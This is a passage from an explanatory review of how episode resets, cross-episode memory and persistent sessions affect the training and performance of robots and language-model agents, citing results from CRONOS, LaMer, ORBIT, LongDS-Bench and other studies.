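SAC had mostly succeeded at a similar reaching task in Wan and colleagues' experiments, also without resets. One likely reason is that their target jumped every 50 steps whether or not the arm had touched it. Like the salad ingredients, the moving target added some of the variety that resets would otherwise provide.

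### Robots that start with experience

All these agents began with random weights. Robot makers now often start with a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It has already learnt from many recorded demonstrations, so it might handle the lack of resets better.

*CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulation with two such models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA. Each of four scenes has two objects and two places to put them, and the robot gets instructions like "put the object on the plate". It has 80 steps for each task and then gets a new instruction. T is the number of steps between scene resets, so at T = 80 the objects go back to standard positions before every task. At T = 320 the robot does four tasks in a row without a reset, so each later task starts with the objects wherever the previous one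 left them. Wu and colleagues call this non-episodic training, though the scene is still reset after every fourth task.

| T | Scene reset after | OpenVLA success | SpatialVLA success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | every task | 65% | 65% |
| 320 | every 4 tasks | 37% | 25% |
| 2,560 | every 32 tasks | 0% | 2% |

These figures come from tests on single tasks with the objects in familiar positions. Training on demonstrations evidently didn't protect the models, and in one respect it made matters worse, because demonstrations usually start with the arm in the same pose, whereas without resets the arm starts wherever it last stopped. Moving the arm back to the standard pose between tasks, which a program can do without human help, raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points at T = 320 and by 10 at T = 2,560.

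The remaining trouble was the objects. They spread out over the table and eventually fell off or ended up beyond the arm's reach, after which no attempt could succeed until the next reset. Wu and colleagues tried several remedies with SpatialVLA at T = 2,560, where the arm reset alone gave 14 per cent:

- Resetting every 320 steps for the first 600,000 steps, and only then every 2,560, gave 40 per cent.
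- Checking the scene between tasks and resetting it if an object was out of reach gave 64 per cent.
- Training the model to put objects back itself did no better than periodic resets alone.

The last result is weaker evidence against learned resets than it looks, because it comes from a test of only half the method. Wu and colleagues explain that putting an object back is as hard to learn as the original task, and that the robot can lose the object while practising. But their version, as they describe it, alternates between the task and its reversal without Eysenbach and colleagues' early aborts, which are meant to prevent such losses.

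Checking the scene works because it uses resets where they are needed, and it was still the best approach when every method was limited to 1,000 resets. But the check currently reads the objects' positions directly from the simulator. A real robot would have to judge from its cameras whether the scene was beyond recovery.

### Easier to learn, but less prepared

On most of these measures, agents learn better with resets. But resets also limit the situations an agent encounters, so an agent that has always started from a tidy table may be unable to work at an untidy one.

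Sharma and colleagues saw signs of this in 2021, though only on the mug task, which is easy. They started policies that had learnt the task from random positions instead of the usual ones. The policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4 per cent of its performance. The one trained with a return policy lost 14.3 per cent, and the one whose return phase chose increasingly difficult starting positions lost 2 per cent.

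Wu and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained both models at T = 80 and at T = 320 for the same 2.9 million steps. They then gave each model four tasks in a row with no scene reset, starting from a layout in which objects touched or overlapped. On the first task, the two settings gave about the same results. On the second, OpenVLA succeeded 40 per cent of the time after training at T = 320 and 26 per cent at T = 80, while SpatialVLA succeeded 33 per cent and 18 per cent of the time. By the fourth task, training with fewer resets, at T = 320, gave OpenVLA nearly double the success rate it had at T = 80, and SpatialVLA triple. The pattern was similar for sequences of tasks not seen in training.

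This is consistent with the earlier drop from 65 per cent to 37 or 25, which came from training without the arm reset and was measured on a single task in a tidy scene. With the arm reset, training at T = 320 seems to reduce performance only slightly on the first task, and it improves performance on the ones that follow.

Part of the advantage is that the test resembles the training. The models trained at T = 320 had practised runs of exactly four tasks, while those trained at T = 80 had never had to start from the results of their own last attempt. The sequence test didn't include models trained at T = 2,560 or runs longer than four tasks, so we don't know from it whether still fewer resets would help further. It was also done entirely in simulation.

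The result still bears on the premise missing from Ray's argument, that keeping boundaries will eventually have more drawbacks than removing them. A designer can avoid the labour of putting objects back by training in a simulator. But even there, training with frequent resets can leave a robot poorly prepared to work without them. A designer whose robot must work a whole shift without help therefore has a reason to make resets rarer during training. No experiment here gives a reason to remove them from the start, however, and SpatialVLA did better at T = 2,560 when its resets were frequent early in training.

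## Can an agent be trained to learn across several episodes?

Designers can train an agent across several attempts at a task by resetting the world between attempts without clearing the agent's memory or cutting off the return. The agent can then use a failed first attempt to do better on the second. This is a common form of *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains agents to learn new tasks quickly from their own experience.

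### Learning with fixed weights

Two groups proposed much the same method in November 2016. In the version by Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, the unit of training is a *trial*, which means several episodes on one task with memory carried between them. (It has nothing to do with the tone-and-sugar trials of the mice.) Training goes like this:

1. The program draws a task at random, such as a maze with a target somewhere inside.
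2. The agent plays one episode. Its policy is a *recurrent network*, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. Besides the current view of the maze, the network receives its last action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode.
3. The agent goes back to the start of the same maze, with the target in the same place, and keeps its internal state.
4. After the last episode of the trial, the program clears the internal state and draws another maze.
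5. The program adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over a whole trial.

No single route suits every maze, so the weights can't just store one. The best weights make the agent search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in the second. They store a procedure for learning about a maze, and the agent keeps what it learns in its internal state. After training, the agent will still improve from one episode to the next even if the weights stay fixed. In a language model, the text in the context takes the place of the internal state, and researchers call the result *in-context reinforcement learning*.

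Duan and colleagues trained an agent on small mazes with two episodes per trial. In mazes it hadn't seen before, its successful runs averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, though it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. When they let it continue for five episodes, the last three averaged between 42.6 and 43.9 steps, so the agent kept most of its gain but didn't improve further after the second episode.

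They also tried slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, the trained network won 83.5 times on average, against 82.8 for the Gittins index, an established mathematical method, and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it won 438.9 times, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same kind of network matched the Gittins index when it was trained to imitate it, so the network could represent a better procedure than the one reinforcement learning had found.

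That result fits the theory. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a network trained in this way approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, the best policy for an agent that knows how common each task is but not which one it faces. This requires a sufficiently expressive network and a training process that finds the best possible weights. With 50 machines, the shortfall evidently came from the training process rather than the network.

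Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, tested whether such an agent would give up immediate reward for information. (They use "episode" for what Duan and colleagues call a trial.) In each task, their agent had five pulls on a set of eleven levers. Nine levers gave a reward of 1 and one gave 5, but the lever that gave 5 changed from task to task. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the lever that gave 5, so a reward of 0.2 meant it was the second lever.

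Pulling the eleventh lever first earns only 0.55 on average, while any of the others would earn 1.4. But the agent can then pull the best lever four times for 5 each, which brings the average total to about 20.6. Trying ordinary levers until one gives 5 earns an average total of 11. The agent learnt to pull the eleventh lever once and then the best one every time, and it still did this when tested with its weights frozen.

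Such an agent learns a procedure fitted to the tasks it trained on. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained agents on pairs of levers in which a good left lever always meant a bad right one. These agents did well on similar pairs, but when the two levers were independent, they did worse than agents without that training. So an agent that can learn with fixed weights may still learn poorly outside the kinds of tasks it trained on.

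### The return across episodes

Nine years later, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the idea to language models with a method called LaMer. For an action in episode n of a trial, the return is

return within episode n + g × (return of episode n+1) + g² × (return of episode n+2) + …

up to the last episode of the trial. The *cross-episode discount factor* g lies between 0 and 1, and a separate factor discounts rewards within each episode. Setting g to 0 restores the ordinary return cutoff, while at g = 1 a success in a later episode counts as much as one now.

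Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The safe door gives a reward of 0.6. The unknown door gives either 1 or 0, with equal chance, and its reward stays the same for the whole task. In a single episode the agent should take the safe door, because the unknown one gives only 0.5 on average.

Now give the agent two episodes and a memory. If it tries the unknown door first and gets 1, it can take that door again. If it gets 0, it can go back to the safe one. The second episode is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the two plans compare as follows:

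explore first: 0.5 + 0.8g

play safe twice: 0.6 + 0.6g

Exploring is better when g exceeds 0.5. At LaMer's default of 0.6, exploring is worth 0.98, compared with 0.96 for not exploring. A third episode gives the agent longer to use the information, so the threshold falls to about 0.37.

Both changes to the boundary are necessary here. An agent with the longer return but no memory wouldn't know in the second episode what it had found in the first. It could do no better than 0.6 in the second episode, so trying the unknown door would lose it 0.1 with no later benefit. An agent with memory but the old return cutoff could use the information once it had it, but training would give it no incentive to give up reward to get it. With both changes, opening the unknown door becomes inner exploration in the sense of the reply to Ray, because training now gives the agent an incentive to do it.

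### LaMer's results

LaMer gives a language model up to three attempts at a task, each from the same initial state. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next one. The reflection and the record of the attempt go into the next attempt's context. Training also rewards the reflection according to how well the next attempt goes.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on four environments. In Sokoban, the agent pushes two boxes onto targets and can see the whole board. In MineSweeper, it must uncover every safe square of a six-by-six board with three hidden mines. In Webshop, a simulated online shop, it must buy a product that fits a description. ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text. LaMer compared trials in groups of 8, with three episodes per trial, while ordinary reinforcement learning compared separate episodes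 in groups of 24, so both used the same amount of data per update.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts (pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3) for the first three environments. The first three methods only prompt the model. The next four are reinforcement learning algorithms that reward single episodes. GiGPO is related to GRPO and is meant for tasks with many steps.

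| | Zero-shot | ReAct | Reflexion | PPO | RLOO | GRPO | GiGPO | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, one attempt | 6.8 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 22.9 | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| Sokoban, two | 9.8 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 15.4 | 16.6 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 52.0 |
| Sokoban, three | 12.9 | 12.5 | 12.1 | 16.8 | 18.8 | 27.0 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper, one attempt | 4.5 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 29.7 | 48.8 | 36.3 | 52.0 | 44.1 |
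| MineSweeper, two | 6.6 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 34.2 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 54.9 | 66.4 |
| MineSweeper, three | 8.6 | 10.9 | 9.8 | 35.5 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop, one attempt | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 53.1 | 67.6 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 67.8 |
| Webshop, two | 2.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 73.0 | 74.6 | 84.4 |
| Webshop, three | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 54.9 | 69.1 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

After three attempts, LaMer leads GiGPO by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) On MineSweeper and Webshop it trails at first, as the two-door agent does when it tries the unknown door. LaMer also beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all six types of ALFWorld task, including two that were new to it. On one of the new types, cooling an object, it succeeded 81.0 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning.

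Whether a weaker start is worthwhile depends on g. A LaMer trial ends at the first success, which earns a reward of 10. If g is 0.6 and we ignore the discount within episodes, a success counts for 10 on the first attempt, 6 on the second and 3.6 on the third. By that measure, LaMer averages 6.0 per task on MineSweeper and GiGPO averages 5.4. GiGPO is still the better choice for someone who needs the board cleared on the first attempt.

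Part of LaMer's lead comes from its memory of earlier attempts, which the other trained agents in the table lacked. When Jiang and colleagues gave GiGPO's agent the same kind of memory, its score after three attempts rose to 47.9 on Sokoban and 60.4 on MineSweeper, and fell slightly to 74.0 on Webshop. This reduces LaMer's lead to 8 points on Sokoban and 14 on MineSweeper, which is a better estimate of what training across episodes adds.

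Jiang and colleagues also varied what the agent remembers. Keeping only the reflections, without the records, gave 56.4 per cent on Sokoban, 80.5 on MineSweeper and 92.8 on Webshop. All three scores were higher than when the agent kept both. Keeping only the records gave 34.8 per cent on Sokoban, below GiGPO without any memory. So clearing part of the memory at the episode boundary helped, provided the agent first wrote down what mattered. They suggest that reflections alone give more concise guidance.

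The training took about twice as long as ordinary reinforcement learning. Separate episodes can run side by side on many machines, but the second attempt in a trial can't start until the first has finished.

### Rewarding the last attempt

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, chose a different objective. Their method rewards each episode for its improvement on the one before. If the three episodes earn R₁, R₂ and R₃, the rewards add up to

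R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

so only the last episode counts. (This is exact only without discounting. Yang and colleagues set the cross-episode factor at 0.6, which leaves the first episode with a weight of 0.4.) In the two-door task, an agent that cares only about the last episode should always explore first, because 0.8 is more than 0.6 however much the first attempt loses. That is reasonable in a game, where the reset erases the loss, but it would be a bad objective for a robot that could break something in its first attempt.

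Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with three episodes per trial, and added two games against opponents with fixed habits that the agent had to work out. They report the final success rate as the percentage of tasks the agent had solved at least once by the last episode. Some tests ran for more than three episodes.

| | GiGPO | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webshop | 79.7 | 70.3 | 100.0 |
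| Sokoban | 71.9 | 68.8 | 77.3 |
| ALFWorld | 88.3 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Kuhn poker (a three-card game) | 65.6 | 59.4 | 65.6 |

MAGE starts with low scores, 66.4 per cent on Webshop and 40.6 per cent on Sokoban in the first episode, as we would expect from its objective.

The LaMer column is more surprising, because in this rerun LaMer does worse than plain GiGPO on Webshop and Sokoban, two of the four environments where Jiang and colleagues had found a clear advantage. The settings differed, since Yang and colleagues let the model reason at length before acting and Jiang and colleagues had switched that off. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival's method well than their own. Still, the two papers together leave it uncertain how much a cumulative return across episodes helps and how much the benefit depends on training details.

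### Unfamiliar games

Both of these methods were tested mostly on environments the agent had trained in. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained models on five games, including Wordle, Hangman and Blackjack, and tested them on two others: Maze, where the agent sees only the squares next to it, and Mastermind, where it has to deduce a hidden sequence.

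Their method, ORBIT, is simpler than LaMer. The agent plays three episodes of the same task and keeps the whole transcript, with no instruction to reflect. The return is the number of successful episodes, with no discount between them (g = 1). GRPO then compares whole trials. If four trials contain 3, 1, 0 and 0 successes, the mean is 1 and every token in the first trial gets an advantage of +2. A useful experiment in the first episode therefore shares the credit for the successes that follow.

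The table shows the share of tasks that an 8-billion-parameter model solved in the third episode. The ordinary reinforcement learning used the same five games but rewarded each episode separately.

| | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

These figures cover only the third episode, so an agent can't raise them just by having more chances. On Mastermind, ordinary training left the model worse than before, while ORBIT more than doubled its success. Averaged across the two games, a 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which has since been superseded. Larger models gained mostly in the third episode, and the largest did slightly worse in the first, perhaps because it spent more of that episode gathering information.

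This is the best evidence here that a model can learn a fairly general way of learning from its own attempts, though two small games are a narrow test. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a more practical task in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*. They trained search agents that write a reflection after each episode and use it in the next.

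The later tasks can differ from the first. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, trained models on a series of different tasks in one environment. In their simplest game, the agent crosses a frozen lake using four buttons, A to D, and each new environment changes which direction each button moves it. Between tasks the agent writes itself a hint, which ideally records what the buttons do. Each attempt's return is the average reward of that task and all later ones, so an agent that fails the first of four tasks and then solves the other three still gets a return of 0.75 for the first.

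Training raised the success rate on a task attempted from scratch from 18 to 45 per cent. That rate couldn't go much higher, because an agent that doesn't yet know what each button does may fall through the ice while finding out. On the fourth task in a series, training raised the success rate from 28 to 76 per cent.

### What remains of the boundary

In LaMer and ORBIT, the four jobs of an episode boundary no longer happen at the same moment.

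| | Between two episodes of a trial | At the end of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| World reset | Yes, to the same task | Yes, to a new task |
| Return cutoff | No, though LaMer discounts | Yes |
| Memory clearing | No | Yes |
| Update point | No | Yes, after a batch of trials |

The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same shift in update timing for RL², whose weights change only once every K episodes.

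This partly supports Ray. Within a trial, his two kinds of exploration have merged, because the agent has an incentive to experiment in one episode to do better in the next. Between trials, they are as separate as before, because the return for one trial excludes any benefit to later trials.

The trial also depends heavily on resets. The agent must face the same task again to benefit from its first attempt, and training requires several copies of the whole trial to compare. LaMer may start one MineSweeper board 24 times for a single update. The boundaries inside a trial are still substantive by Meinert and colleagues' test, because the reset erases consequences and allows repeated sampling. The RL² network also receives the end of each episode as an input.

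A designer could try to delay the outer boundary by making trials longer, but the context has to hold everything the agent remembers. Lin and colleagues stopped at three episodes because their models could hold only about 32,000 tokens. Reflections and hints take up less room than full transcripts, so they may allow longer trials.

Researchers in this field are not trying to get rid of the episode either. Duan and colleagues found in 2016 that clearing part of the network's internal state after each episode brought no improvement, but they still expected designs that used the episodic structure to do much better. *METTA*, published in October 2026, is such a design. It trains over full trials and has one memory for adapting within an episode and another for collecting information across episodes.

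## How do language-model agents perform when nothing is reset between tasks?

LaMer's agent gets a fresh copy of the same board after each failed attempt, but an AI office assistant that deletes the wrong file on Monday will still be missing it on Tuesday. The assistant is working in a *persistent session*, a run in which context, files or other state carry over from one task to the next. Its weights stay fixed, so anything it learns on Monday has to be stored outside them to be available on Tuesday.

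| What can persist | Example | How to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | This morning's instructions | Start a new conversation |
| Summary of earlier conversation | "Two of the five reports are finished" | Leave it out of the context |
| Notes | "This client wants invoices in euros" | Edit or delete them |
| Files and program state | Half-edited code, a table held in memory | Restore a saved copy or restart the program |
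| Outside systems | A sent email, a published post | Often impossible |

An operator can usually clear one part of an agent's state and keep the rest. In *NavHarness* (2026), an agent carries out one navigation task after another in the same house. Each task starts with a new conversation, but the agent keeps its floor maps, a list of named places, records of earlier tasks and notes about the house.

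### Replacing the conversation with a summary

A model's context has a maximum length, and a long session eventually fills it. The usual remedy is *compaction*:

1. The program that runs the agent detects that the context is nearly full.
2. The model writes a summary of what it has done, what it has found out and what remains.
3. The program replaces the older messages with the summary.
4. The agent carries on with the same task, and its files and the outside world stay as they were.

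Compaction partly does one of the four jobs of an episode boundary, which is clearing memory. The agent loses anything the summary leaves out unless it is also in a file.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026) gives an example of an agent furnishing a living room from a simulated shop over six sessions. In the first session, it finds a velvet sofa, records the upholstery material in a file and buys the sofa. It then writes its next objective, choosing the lighting, in a second file. After the program replaces its messages, the agent reads the second file and continues. Its choice in the second session follows the note about velvet, even though that session's instructions don't mention velvet.

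As with LaMer's reflections, training encourages an agent to write notes like these only if its return includes the later rewards they bring. Researchers have begun to train agents this way. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) builds six-session shopping tasks from 720 products and clears the transcript between sessions but keeps the files for the whole episode. Its other training tasks involve repairing software, searching for evidence and building machine-learning models. *FC-SWE* (2026) mentions a method called CompactionRL, which estimates advantages across compaction points. These research methods don't show how common such training is among developers of commercial models.

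Restarting an agent's run during training doesn't always make the agent more accurate. In *LexiHorizon* (2026), the training program restarted a search agent's run when its active text passed 32,768 tokens, up to three times per rollout. Compared with training without restarts, accuracy fell from 59.8 to 57.5 per cent on one benchmark, stayed at 35.9 on another and rose from 38.5 to 40.4 on a third. Restarts were off during these tests, so the differences come from what the model had learned. The restarts did make training faster per token.

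### How errors build up

"No Reset", by Romain Froger and colleagues, tests agents in persistent sessions. The paper was under review for ICLR 2027 when Voss (2026) reported on it for a news site in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*. Froger and colleagues made sequential versions of two benchmarks, in which the conversation, memory, files and effects of earlier actions all carry over from one task to the next. GAIA2 simulates applications such as email, calendars and shopping, with new messages arriving while the agent works (*Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, 2026). SWE-Bench Pro consists of software engineering tasks.

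According to Voss, agents that did well on single tasks became noticeably less reliable as context, files and earlier mistakes accumulated. The article doesn't give the size of the decline, so it supports little beyond the direction of the effect.

Froger and colleagues' remedy is *sequential reinforcement learning*, or Seq-RL, which trains the agent on sequences of tasks instead of isolated ones, so it has to deal with the results of its own earlier actions. Voss reports that this made agents more reliable in continuous operation and that the benefit extended to new kinds of task without further training. This result fits the CRONOS results, where robots trained with less frequent resets did better from the second task onwards. Each training sequence still ends, so Seq-RL makes episode boundaries less frequent but does not remove them.

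*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how performance deteriorates during a session. Its 68 data-analysis tasks contain about 33 requests each, and later requests depend on earlier ones. For example, a user might define "high-activity users" as those with at least 10 sessions, raise the cutoff to 20, and much later ask for a result under the original definition. The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48 per cent of requests correctly on average. Across the models, accuracy was nearly 47 percentage points lower in the last tenth of a task than in the first.

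Between 52 and 69 per cent of the errors, depending on the model, came from mishandling the accumulated analysis. The most common was an otherwise correct step that used a wrong earlier result. Agents rarely failed just because they couldn't recall something. They also took about four fewer steps per request late in a task than early on, which suggests that they checked less even though there was more to check.

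Xu and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 the same tasks but restarted its programming environment once. This reset erased the variables and intermediate results but kept the conversation, from which the agent had to rebuild what it needed. They grouped the tasks by the agent's accuracy on the remaining requests when there was no reset. The reset helped slightly on tasks where that accuracy was below 70 per cent, but did substantial harm where it was above 70 per cent.

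Their explanation is that restarting removes corrupted results from a bad session and useful ones from a good session. That is plausible, but chance would produce some of the same pattern. Suppose a task's accuracy varies randomly between 60 and 80 per cent from run to run. If the original run reaches 80, the task goes into the high group, and a second run will score lower on average with or without a reset. Tasks that went badly by chance will likewise tend to improve. GPT-5.4's overall score varied little between repeated runs, but individual tasks can vary more. Chance could account for all of the slight benefit to weak sessions, but the larger harm to strong ones is harder to explain this way. A second run without a reset would separate the effect of restarting from chance.

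### A faster start for research agents

A persistent session can accumulate knowledge as well as errors. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* on machine-learning research, where an agent edits code, runs experiments and submits solutions. In one series of tasks, the agent always gets the same 150 measurements of each example but has to predict something different each time. In another, it looks for equations that become simpler after a suitable change of variables.

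Five agents worked through nine such series of three to five tasks, with 30 minutes for each task by default. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from task to task, and another started every task without them. The main measure of efficiency was the best score so far, averaged over the whole 30 minutes and counted as 0 until the first valid solution. If one agent's first valid solution earns 80 points after 3 minutes, another's earns 80 after 12, and neither agent improves on it, their averages are 72 and 48, although their final scores are the same.

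The table shows how many points persistence added or subtracted. It excludes the first task in each series because there was nothing to carry over yet.

| Agent | Final score without persistence | Change in first solution | Change in efficiency | Change in final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
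| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |

Every agent reached its first valid solution sooner when nothing was reset between tasks, Kimi K3 by 9.2 minutes and Sonnet 4.6 by 8.6. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the persistent agents' best solutions scored 24 points higher on average than those of agents that were reset. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only Sonnet's final score improved much with persistence.

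Some of the smaller differences may be noise. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, its efficiency gain varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the average gain of 6.1. Most of the other comparisons were single runs. The gains of about 21 points for Kimi K3 and Sonnet are much less likely to be noise.

Qin and colleagues used several controls to examine where the gains from persistence came from. When they compared equal numbers of submitted solutions, persistence still gave Sonnet an advantage of 6.5 points and gave Kimi K3 and GPT-5.4 smaller ones, but the other two agents gained almost nothing. The pattern was similar when they measured time from the first valid solution. When they also subtracted that solution's score, every agent did worse with persistence than without it.

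This last control is rather strict, because an agent that starts with a better solution has less room to improve it. Still, earlier tasks seem to have helped the agents start faster or with a better solution, with no sign that they had become better at improving a solution afterwards.

In a further test on one series about energy data, every task began with a new session, and agents could carry lessons forward only by writing cards that recorded a claim, the evidence for it and the conditions in which it might fail. Compared with cards from an unrelated series, cards from earlier tasks in the same series improved the first solutions of three agents by 2.6 to 5.9 points but lowered their efficiency. They made Sonnet's first solution worse but greatly improved its efficiency. For Sonnet and GPT-5.4, relevant and irrelevant cards improved the final score by similar amounts over having no cards.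 In one case, very specific cards led Sonnet to keep using a weaker type of model.

Persistence also matters less when the agent has more time. On one series with time limits of 15, 30 and 60 minutes, it improved GPT-5.6 Sol's final results less as the limit grew, because an agent without earlier experience could catch up by experimenting.

### Notes that go out of date

Some facts take an agent too much work to rediscover every time. For *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 18 simulated workplaces, including a cinema booking office and a railway ticket office, where the agent has to find out how things are organised and which rules apply. They gave 20 models the same 352 tasks twice. In one run the models kept their notes and could search their history, and in the other they lost both after every task. In both runs, each task began with a new conversation,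 but the workplace was never reset between tasks.

Keeping experience raised GPT-6 Astra's average score from 25.9 to 77.5 out of 100, Claude Opus 5.5's from 21.9 to 75.0, and Gemini 4 Argon's from 25.9 to 81.1, the highest score with experience. The benefit is so large partly because each workplace is designed to limit the resources an agent can use for searching, so an agent without notes can't rediscover everything. The research agents, by contrast, could keep experimenting until their time ran out, and the strongest ones did well from a fresh start.

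Huang and colleagues also made 26 changes to the workplaces without telling the agents. For example, a delivery directory might move while the delivery policy stays the same, so the agent should update only the location in its notes. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 50.4 on the first task after a change, compared with 81.1 overall. By the end of that task, no model had recorded more than 38 per cent of the new information.

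To distinguish failing to revise notes from never having learned the information, they followed 487 cases in which a model's notes had been correct before the change. The notes contained 21 per cent of the replacement information after the first affected task and 65 per cent after the fourth. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because an agent can't correct a note until it sees evidence of the change in a task. Over the same four tasks, the notes kept between 88 and 91 per cent of the information that was still valid, so failing to correct old notes was a bigger problem than losing good ones.

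More activity didn't necessarily mean more correction. GPT-5.5 went through more rounds of tool use after a change but attempted to edit its notes slightly less often, 0.97 times per task instead of 1.08. (GPT-6 Astra, itself one of the contestants, judged whether the notes were correct, while ordinary programs with fixed rules scored the tasks.)

Agents also sometimes failed at tasks even when their notes correctly recorded everything they needed. In *EvoLink-Bench*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in interdependent office, programming and research tasks. They compared agents that kept nothing, agents whose saved state was frozen and agents that continued to update it. Across 19,635 scored tasks, further updates didn't reliably improve later work. Agents that got better at remembering facts and preferences didn't necessarily get better at carrying out a procedure.

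### When a reset is slow or impossible

In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) train agents to use apps on Android phones that run in the cloud. Restoring a phone completely takes several minutes, which is too slow to do after every episode, so their program normally just returns to the home screen. Changed files and copied text may still be there when the next episode starts, and no reset of the phone can undo a social media post.

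The researchers expect an agent that trains with this leftover state to cope better in real use. Their experiments show that the system can train an agent stably, but not that the leftover state helps. They still restore the phones completely from time to time, because a limited set of tasks could otherwise become trivial. For example, if the task is to set an alarm for seven and an earlier run has already set it, the next agent has nothing to do.

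The system can also make the agent responsible for preparing and tidying up. A task then has three phases:

1. In the setup phase, the agent creates the conditions the task needs, such as making sure that a file exists.
2. In the execution phase, it carries out the user's instruction.
3. In the teardown phase, it returns the phone to a neutral state, for example by deleting a file it created.

The agent starts the next phase only after it completes the current one. This extends Eysenbach and colleagues' return policy to software and has the same weakness, which is that an agent can clean up only the changes that are reversible.

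Methods that compare many attempts from the same starting point are even harder to use on live websites. In his 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that a thousand agents can't all practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular sites instead, but Patel says this is labour-intensive. Beechey and colleagues use PPO, which doesn't depend on identical restarts, though they chose it because GRPO gives every action equal credit, which works poorly in long interactions.

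### What to keep, what to clear and who decides

A designer can decide separately for each kind of state whether to keep it between tasks. Facts about a particular workplace are worth keeping if they take a lot of searching to find and the agent checks them when something unexpected happens. General lessons need more caution, because a lesson that was right for one dataset can stop an agent from trying something better on the next. Qin and colleagues recommend recording where a lesson came from and when it applies, and revising it when the evidence changes.

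Working state, such as variables and half-finished code, is worth keeping while it is correct. Clearing it on a fixed schedule would remove errors from some sessions but discard correct work in others. Clearing it after a failed check makes more sense, and keeping the conversation or notes would let the agent rebuild what it loses. A saved copy from before the error would reduce the work of rebuilding.

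The agent has the most information about its own work, but it isn't a reliable judge of when to start again. The data-analysis agents did less work per request as their sessions went on, and the agents in the simulated workplaces left many outdated notes uncorrected. In *NavHarness*, the agent can ask to end a task, but a separate program decides whether the conversation continues, closes or passes its experience to a new attempt. That program also ends the task if the agent runs out of budget or stops acting.

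An agent's conversation might end after an hour, its working state might last until a check fails, and its notes might last for years. Neither the agent nor the program running it can rely on resetting outside systems later, so before the agent sends an email, someone has to decide whether it should go out.

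## Must an agent's weights keep changing after deployment?

An AI office assistant may keep notes for years while its weights stay as they were at release. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes fixed weights as normal practice. Developers may train a new version on user feedback, test it and release it, but the model doesn't learn while people are using it.

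If agents can adapt well enough without changing their weights after deployment, developers can keep training them in short, repeatable episodes, even if the deployed agents run without a break. But if agents have to keep changing their weights to perform well, part of their training will come from experience that nobody can restart.

### The case for notes and new models

Much of what a new employee has to learn is information, such as who approves expenses and which supplier tends to deliver late. An agent can write that down. Suppose a model's context holds 1 million tokens and the agent keeps half of that free for its current job. If it does ten jobs a day and adds 200 tokens of notes after each, the notes will take 250 days to fill the other half. Longer documents can stay on disk, with only a line in the context giving their location.

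By the time the notes fill up, the developer will probably have released a new model. The new model can use the notes and shorten them, and it will also have any general skills added by its own training. The weights still change, but only in the developer's data centre.

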